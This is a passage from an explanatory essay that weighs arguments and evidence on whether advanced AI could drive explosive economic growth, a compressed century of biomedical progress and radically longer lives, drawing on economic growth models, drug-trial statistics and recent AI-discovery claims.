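Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Progress can stay steady only if *R*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology then improves by 1.25 per cent a year. If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero.

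This is roughly what has happened so far. The effective number of researchers in the world rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same. People could quickly make copies of AIs that do research, so research effort could grow much faster than 4 per cent a year.

The second loop runs through production. Today, a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines could do every task, output would be proportional to capital, *Y* = *BK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings and *B* is how much each unit produces in a year. If people invest a fraction *i* of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate *iB* − δ. For example, an economy that invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its capital a year, and has capital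 worth two and a half years of output (so *B* is 0.4) would grow by 3 per cent a year, which is an ordinary rate. If new ideas doubled *B*, growth would rise to 11 per cent, and if they doubled it again, to 27 per cent. Replacing workers with machines removes a limit on growth, but growth then speeds up only if the machines keep getting better.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined these ideas in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production consists of many tasks, which machines gradually take over. An economy can keep automating for a very long time while growing at a steady rate, because the things machines make get cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The tasks people still do then limit growth. Growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

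Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, adds a historical argument. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, and over the very long run growth sped up. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy that gets richer can afford to build more of them. Davidson counts growth as explosive above about 30 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than three years.

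Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Doubling the workers and machines roughly doubles output, and better ideas raise it further, so an economy that can build its own workers has increasing returns to scale. They consider nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it isn't warranted.

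### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify the research loop. Their target is a hundred years of technological progress in ten years, which is ten times the average pace of the past century.

They first calculate that making progress ten times as fast straight away would take about 21.5 times the research effort (10^(1/0.75)), because some work is duplicated. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, research effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, ten times its normal rate, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The product is about 620, so they conclude that research effort has to rise roughly 600-fold in a decade.

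They compare this with the growth of AI. They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. They don't assume that this growth lasts. In their conservative scenario, AI matches the total research effort of humans just as developers become unable to make training runs bigger. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. The equation gives more than three hundred years of progress for that growth.

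Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take a fixed time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from American data that labour makes up about 70 per cent of research spending, and they adjust the equation accordingly. To be safe, they raise the requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. They therefore think a century of progress in a decade is likely once AI reaches parity with human researchers, unless people agree to slow down.

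The margin is smaller than it looks, because it depends on the form of the equation. In a footnote, the paper considers a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. This could be true if a growing number of AI researchers quickly used up the work they can do in parallel, then had to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. In that version, ten million times the research effort makes progress only about thirteen times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that its case "no longer seems clear" on this assumption. Nobody has observed a millionfold rise in research effort in any field, so the evidence can't really settle which form is right at that scale.

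MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to "more than double average incomes". They assume that technology has added about 1 per cent a year to incomes, which compounds to a factor of 2.7 over a hundred years, or growth of 170 per cent (not 270 per cent, as they write). If all of that growth came within ten years, incomes would rise by more than 10 per cent a year. They don't claim this will happen, because new technology takes time to spread.

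A factor of 2.7 would be wonderful, but it is much less than the word "explosion" suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on robots for anything larger. They imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and works about five times the hours of someone paid $50,000 a year. It would do $250,000 worth of work a year, less perhaps $25,000 in running costs, and would earn back its price in under six months. If owners spent the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double every six months or so. But this calculation values each robot's work at today's wages. The billionth robot would be worth much less than the first, because robots would already be doing the most valuable jobs available to them. The figures are better evidence that companies would rush to build robots than that the economy would keep doubling twice a year.

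### How bottlenecks limit the gains

A bottleneck is a necessary step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a job takes ten days, and AI does nine days of the work instantly. The job still takes one day. In general, if a share *s* of the work can't be sped up, the whole speeds up by at most

1/*s*

If 30 per cent of the work becomes instantaneous, *s* is 0.7 and output rises by at most 43 per cent. If 90 per cent becomes instantaneous, *s* is 0.1 and output can rise up to tenfold. So most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few steps. Going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold.

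In a whole economy, people can partly get round a bottleneck by using more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. The most detailed recent model of the problem, in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), allows for this. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, nothing can replace anything else, and when it is 1 or more, no single task is essential. If some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output rises by a factor of (1/*s*)^(σ/(1 − σ)), where *s* is now the share of spending on the other tasks. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple rule.

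The following figures, worked out from the formula for illustration, show how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of the work made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, so even infinitely good AI programmers would add just 1 or 2 per cent to output if they only replaced the software people already buy. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work someone could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, making this work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

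These figures are low partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed. If AI did all the office work, the office workers could move into other jobs and produce more there, but the calculation leaves them idle. The value of σ matters even more. With 90 per cent of the work automated, output could almost triple or rise a thousandfold, depending on σ. Jones and Tonetti mention an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young (2025), though for substitution between capital and labour rather than between tasks. Any such estimate comes from an economy in which machines were improving by a few per cent a year, so it may be a poor guide to how people would rearrange production if intelligence became almost free.

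In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to check whether cheap information can easily replace other inputs in our economy. If it can, then as computing gets cheaper, information technology should take up a growing share of the economy, capital should earn a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus looked for these and similar signs in economic statistics, found that most were missing, and concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end before the current generation of AI, so they can't rule out a later change, but his tests are still useful for detecting one.

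In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses computers to illustrate what he calls weak links. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

History seems to support him. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The gains from improving machines that do the same tasks are soon limited by the tasks that people still do. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, puts automation's contribution to economic growth as a whole at around half.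 The 87 per cent figure is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses automated in which years, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". With a lower value of σ, the figure drops to 57 per cent.

They then simulate the future, with machines gradually taking over the production of ideas as well as goods. In one version, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth speeds up, but it reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income can't describe a real economy, but the result means that a leading sceptical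 model produces explosive growth if machines can eventually do every essential task.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, emphasize delay more than any permanent limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step has usually taken decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around electricity. On this view, an AI laboratory could make a breakthrough every month while hospitals, courts and building firms continued to change at their usual speed.

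### Whether AI would remove the bottlenecks

An obvious reply is that superintelligence could work on the bottlenecks themselves. If there are too few electricians, AI could design robots to do the wiring. If experiments are slow, it could run simulations, or spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the most informative experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse make both points, and add that people would have an enormous incentive to invest in whatever was slowing everything else down. This also somewhat weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A firm has to reorganize itself around a new kind of motor, but an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does might take over the job without any reorganization, or start a competing firm.

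MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply, less convincingly, that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy sciences even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. That may be a reasonable way to count discoveries, but it doesn't work for incomes, because when one sector becomes vastly more productive, people often spend less on it and its share of the economy shrinks. Their own example is farming, which has become so productive that it now accounts for less than 1 per cent of American GDP. They acknowledge in a footnote that productivity growth isn't a simple average of progress across sectors. A century of progress in mathematics and computing, with nothing else improving, would raise incomes by much less than a factor of 2.7.

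Both sides agree that full automation would transform the economy, so much of their disagreement is about the last few per cent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades people may still be comforting dementia patients at night, rewiring renovated buildings, teaching kindergarten and negotiating delicate deals. If 5 per cent of tasks are never automated, automating the other 95 per cent makes output about 3.6 times as large at their preferred value of σ. After that, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year.

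Their examples are of two kinds, which the model treats alike. Rewiring an old building is hard for a robot because the spaces are cramped and what's behind the walls is unpredictable, and a superintelligence might well solve that. Professional sport, another of their examples, needs people only because spectators want to watch people. The same may be partly true of teaching small children. If the only tasks left were ones that people preferred other people to do, measured GDP could grow slowly while everything else was almost free.

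Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger on the optimists' side, responds to a talk by Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth*. The blogger agreed with much of the talk but expected growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because automation would come earlier than Jones assumed. The fastest scenario Jones presented had growth of 13 per cent, which is still far above Jones's estimate of about 2 per cent a year for American growth over the past 150 years.

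### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Software is probably the best place to look for early effects, because AI is good at programming and software needs no factories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads didn't rise to match. By the bottleneck formula, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, it is as if about 64 per cent of the work of releasing software had not sped up at all. This is only a rough illustration, since 180 per cent is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as more speed. The download figures suggest a different limit, which is that users have only so much time and attention, and better programming tools don't give them more.

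Across the whole economy, the measured effects are smaller still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Academic forecasts for the coming decade are in a similar range. In a 2024 paper, Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel, using different data, estimated 0.7. The higher figure would raise productivity by only about 7 per cent in ten years.

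This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the executives weren't using it, but it does count against the idea that large gains in AI capability show up quickly in output. However, output statistics miss some of the benefit, since a free or cheap service can be worth a great deal to people and hardly appear in GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that users get far more value from them than the companies get in revenue.

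Cunningham and colleagues are more interested in whether AI is speeding up its own development. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. Each round of improvement then brings a proportionally larger one, whereas the effect dies away if the product is below 1.

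Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the first number, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They use 6.5 for the third, measured in points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if an extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models sixteen points apart, the older one from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI was making them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026, which works out at 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

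The 9 per cent is probably too high, since it rests on people's impressions of their own productivity. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, a group that tests AI systems, found a reported gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. A doubling over the same sixteen points would be about 4 per cent a point. But the figure may be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the tools much more useful than they did. This growth also means that research effort may be increasing faster than the calculation assumes. If it is, and algorithms are not improving faster too, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

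Fast progress in AI therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with its own model, in which a more productive research system can progress quickly without amplifying itself, and one that has started to amplify itself may not look unusual at first. In the model, companies that learn from each other's improvements can also start this self-amplification collectively, even if none of them could do it alone. Measurements at a single company, like those from Anthropic, could then miss it.

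An explosion in AI research would not necessarily reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could speed up most in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and the design of AI algorithms. An AI system might improve rapidly in those areas but only slowly at running a hospital or judging which products people want. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a way to learn that works in every area.

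The part of the loop in which output pays for more AI is already working within the industry. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and they spend heavily on chips, although most of the money they spend still comes from investors who expect future profits. Cunningham and colleagues leave this part of the loop out of their calculation because they expect it to be slower, so AI progress could speed up even if research alone falls short of the threshold. But expanding AI also requires new data centres and power stations, and in the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least twenty data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

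## Curing disease and slowing ageing

Much of the good that optimists expect from superintelligence is medical. Well-off people can already buy most ordinary goods, so more of them would add little to their wellbeing. But even a billionaire can't buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because none exists. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei says biology is probably the area where science could most "directly and unambiguously" improve human life.

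According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, Kurzweil expects AI to cure diseases that are too complex for today's medicine, and people to be able to rebuild their bodies molecule by molecule within a decade or two. He points out that drug companies can already use computers to find promising molecules in hours rather than years. But those molecules still need a lot of development and testing before they can become treatments.

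### From an idea to a treated patient

Researchers usually start with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, and adjust the molecule until it is potent, stable and able to reach the right tissue. Then they test it on cells and animals, partly to find out whether it is poisonous.

Drug trials in people normally have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results, and the company has to manufacture the drug reliably. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. Many fail in phase 2,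 often because their biological targets matter less in people than they did in mice.

Trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development, as the bottleneck formula shows. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, six of them in trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the programme would still take six years, making it about 1.67 times as fast (10/6). For a tenfold speed-up, the trials would also have to shrink to one year.

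The length of clinical trials limits the speed of each programme, but not how many can run at once. If AI started a hundred programmes together, the successful drugs would all arrive about six years later, as long as there were enough patients and clinics for the trials. So medicine could still improve enormously after a delay. The delay is much longer when researchers need the result of one trial to design the next, since three six-year rounds take eighteen years.

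### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this he means millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He doesn't think they would transform the world in days, because other things limit what intelligence can do, and he lists five:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
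- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer wouldn't help much.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
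- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, though not the physical laws.

He also stresses that his AI would do everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments, rather than just analyse data. Robots or people would do the physical work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His reasons are that the same few researchers often make several of them, many could have been made years earlier, they often come from small projects with little funding, and many don't depend on one another.

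One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists noticed the unusual bacterial DNA behind it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The first approved treatment came in 2023, about 11 years later. If AI had made the connection immediately, patients would have waited about 11 years instead of 36. That is more than three times as fast, which supports Amodei but is well short of tenfold. The example also favours him, because the importance of a discovery is much easier to see afterwards, and biologists in the 1980s lacked some of the knowledge that made this one possible.

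From all this Amodei predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI gives us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to be repeated and can't be rushed. He expects:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, with fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains perhaps holding out
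- a fall of 95 per cent or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths
- prevention of most genetic disease by screening embryos, and cures for most people who already have one
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, though perhaps not repair of existing damage
- cures for most mental illness, and much better treatment of heart disease, diabetes and most other conditions
- a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

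Amodei says that the list rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. The cancer forecast shows how imprecise it is. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and infers that we are on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 78 per cent in 75 years, which is arguably "most". But a 95 per cent fall would take about 148 years, so his forecast requires AI to do more than deliver this century's expected progress sooner.

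Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that his essay seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably keep improving itself, but with diminishing effects on the rest of science. Another commenter suggested that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, but such robots don't look close. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that somebody still has to do the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that robots are still far from being able to do them.

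At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Amodei again said that AI might help to double human lifespans in five to ten years, TechSpot reported. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes powerful AI in almost the same words as before, but writes about its dangers.

### Whether the trials could be shorter

Amodei's main reply to the bottleneck is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. To compare two groups of patients whose outcomes vary with standard deviation σ, a typical trial needs roughly

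16σ²/Δ²

patients in each group, where Δ is the average difference the drug makes. If the drug shifts the outcome by a fifth of σ, the trial needs 400 patients a group. With an effect four times as large, it needs only 25. If AI produced drugs that worked very well, trials could be much smaller, and fewer of them would end in failure.

Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So it takes about 3,000 patients to rule out a risk above one in a thousand, however well the drug works. Trials must also run for five years to find a side effect that takes that long to appear, unless an earlier sign reveals it.

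Amodei's best example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and could have taken about two. But COVID was an unusually easy case. So many people were catching it that the trials recorded enough infections within months, whereas researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for healthy people to decline. Governments also paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

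He hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will predict what a drug does in people, so that fewer trials fail. This could help a lot, but researchers first have to check the predictions against real patients. He also wants less bureaucracy, perhaps through new jurisdictions with lighter rules. He estimates that a really good drug would then take about a year from start to finish, ten times faster than a ten-year programme, which leaves time for "a few tries" in a decade. I find that speed plausible for vaccines and some cancers, but much less so for diseases that develop over decades.

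### AI-designed drugs so far

The best test of an AI-discovered drug in patients that I know of is a trial of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the results.

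It was a phase 2a trial, an early and small test in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for twelve weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial was mainly designed to test safety. Side effects of some kind were common in every group, affecting 71 per cent of patients on placebo and 83 per cent on the highest dose. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo.

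A difference of nearly 120 ml is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse, but only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took placebo. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these gives an interval of about −10 to 250 ml for the difference, so the drug might do nothing. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether it helps people live longer.

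Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1 by the end of 2023, well above the usual rate. Only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase 2, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules with suitable drug-like properties before it became good at choosing targets that affect disease in people. If so, AI had not yet made the kind of progress that would shorten trials. In December 2025, Takeda reported that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had worked in phase 3. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

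Progress in the laboratory has been faster. In *Arc Discoveries*, Patrick Collison describes Germinal, a method for designing antibodies with success rates of up to 22 per cent. Researchers may need to screen only a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models, with little human help, achieved overall hit rates above 20 per cent across 15 targets. The rates ranged from 90 per cent on some targets to zero on others. A hit is a protein that sticks to its target in the laboratory, and it may still fail in animals or people.

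By the autumn of 2026, the large AI companies were also selling general research tools for biologists. Majid, in *Anthropic launches AI tool to speed up drug discovery*, says Anthropic's tool, Claude Science, helps with tasks such as analysing which genes are active in single cells. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have similar products. These tools mostly speed up the years before the trials, so the limit of 1.67 still applies.

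### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

Anthropic has also begun to test Amodei's claim about discoveries directly. It set up a biology research group in the spring of 2026. On 23 September it reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 AI agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They worked for 21 hours on more than 200,000 candidates, picked out 3,500, and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeats about 200 DNA letters long, in viruses that infect bacteria, with a partner gene alongside. They argue that standard software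 would have missed the pattern because it searches only for features specified in advance.

Nobody yet knows what the system does. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* and confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. They have not shown that the supposed enzyme works as an enzyme, let alone that it can edit genes.

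Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The material in his private account included drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the system.

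Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He says information about his research may have reached the model through its training, or people may have guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he thinks the second is more plausible. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims only to have found the repeats and recognized that they might belong to a new system.

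A third possibility is that both groups found the same thing independently, which happens often in science. In that case, Claude did in 21 hours something an expert would also have noticed, which is still useful. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks AI is good at this kind of "needle in a haystack search", but he points out that the agents had expert guidance, since four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real shift, because the AI had to judge for itself what was interesting. He adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, which took decades for CRISPR.

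### Longevity escape velocity

People would need to age more slowly to live much longer, because curing diseases one at a time would add relatively few years. Demographers usually estimate that eliminating all cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years, since the people saved would soon die of something else.

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Kurzweil expects "diligent" people to reach it by 2029. Becker reports that at a festival in 2024, someone asked Kurzweil whether anybody in the audience would live to 500, and he answered "Absolutely". That would require medicine to keep extending life expectancy at this rate for centuries. By one of Bostrom's estimates, people who never aged would live about 1,400 years on average before dying of accidents or other causes. Becker also recalls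 that in 2009 Kurzweil expected that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which doesn't seem to have happened.

Escape velocity is far faster than any historical rise in life expectancy. The record for women's life expectancy rose by 0.243 years per year, about a quarter of the required rate. The gap is wider for people who are already old. Remaining life expectancy for Japanese women aged 65 has risen by only about 0.18 years per year since 1950. Amodei's figures for the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75, give 0.35 years per year, but much of that gain came from saving children, which doesn't extend the remaining lives of adults.

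Halving adults' death rates adds about eight years of life, so for adults to gain a year every year, their death rates would have to halve every eight years, a fall of about 8 per cent a year. Cancer death rates have fallen by 2 per cent a year. If all death rates fell that fast, they would halve in 34 years, and adults would gain a little under a quarter of a year per year, close to the historical rate.

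Kurzweil's date is the least plausible part of his prediction. If trials take six years, a treatment ready in 2029 must have entered them by about 2023, whatever superintelligence discovers later. I know of no drug from that time that has been shown to slow human ageing.

Amodei gives no such date, and says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible. He argues that a lifespan of 150 is "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But that was a rise in the average lifespan, and the longest lives hardly changed. Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has lived that long since. By the eight-year rule, going from 75 to 150 would take more than nine halvings of death rates at every age, a cut of more than 600-fold. Amodei acknowledges that extending the maximum is biologically different from raising the average, but trusts the trend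 anyway. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and some turtles live for 200 years, which at least suggests that the human limit isn't a law of nature.

Japanese women passed Olshansky's 1990 limit within six years. He returned to the question with three colleagues in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), which covers the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, less than a third of escape velocity, and found that gains had slowed overall since 1990. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will survive to 100.

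Later work has mostly supported the view that gains in life expectancy are slowing. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used several methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in rich countries. They expect gains from one generation to the next to be 37 to 52 per cent smaller than in the early twentieth century, and no generation in the study to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown comes from childhood, because so few children now die that there is little room for improvement.

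But Olshansky and his colleagues say their conclusion depends on nobody finding a way to slow ageing markedly. Optimists expect AI to find one, so forecasts from past death rates can't settle the disagreement. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone alive then would reach 150, and he is counting on drugs that slow ageing to win.

Such a drug would be the hardest kind to test quickly, because the obvious test is to wait and see how long people live. Amodei thinks the most important thing missing may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers see within months whether a treatment works. The marker would have to improve only when a person is ageing more slowly. A drug that darkens grey hair makes people look younger without extending their lives, and a drug could likewise improve a blood test result without slowing ageing. To validate a marker,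 researchers have to show that changing it changes how long people live, which also takes years. Amodei concedes in a footnote that even if AI did double the human lifespan within a decade, we might not know it by then.

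## From more goods and longer lives to better lives

A century of technological progress in ten years would let people buy roughly 2.7 times as much as they do now. To estimate how much better off that would make them, economists use a utility function, a formula that converts a person's yearly consumption, *c*, into a level of wellbeing, *u*. The estimate depends heavily on how sharply the function curves.

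### What more consumption adds

In its simplest form, the logarithmic formula is *u* = ln *c*, where *u* is wellbeing and *c* is consumption. Under this formula, each doubling of consumption adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to wellbeing, so exponential growth in consumption produces only linear growth in wellbeing.

If consumption grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 2, wellbeing would rise about nine times as fast. That would be a huge improvement, but wellbeing would still rise by the same amount each year. For it to grow exponentially, the growth rate of consumption would have to keep doubling, from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 16 and so on, and no economy could keep that up for long.

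Some economists think the curve bends more than this, partly because people are more cautious about risking their income than the logarithm implies. A simple formula with a stronger bend is *u* = 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and its present level is 1. *u* stays below 1 however large *c* becomes. The illustrative figures below compare the gains from the two formulas. An extra dollar today is worth the same under both.

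| Consumption (present level = 1) | Gain if *u* = ln *c* | Gain if *u* = 1 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

Under the second formula, doubling consumption gives half of the maximum possible gain, and a tenfold rise gives 90 per cent. Any further growth, including the explosive growth that some economists' models allow, can add only the remaining 10 per cent.

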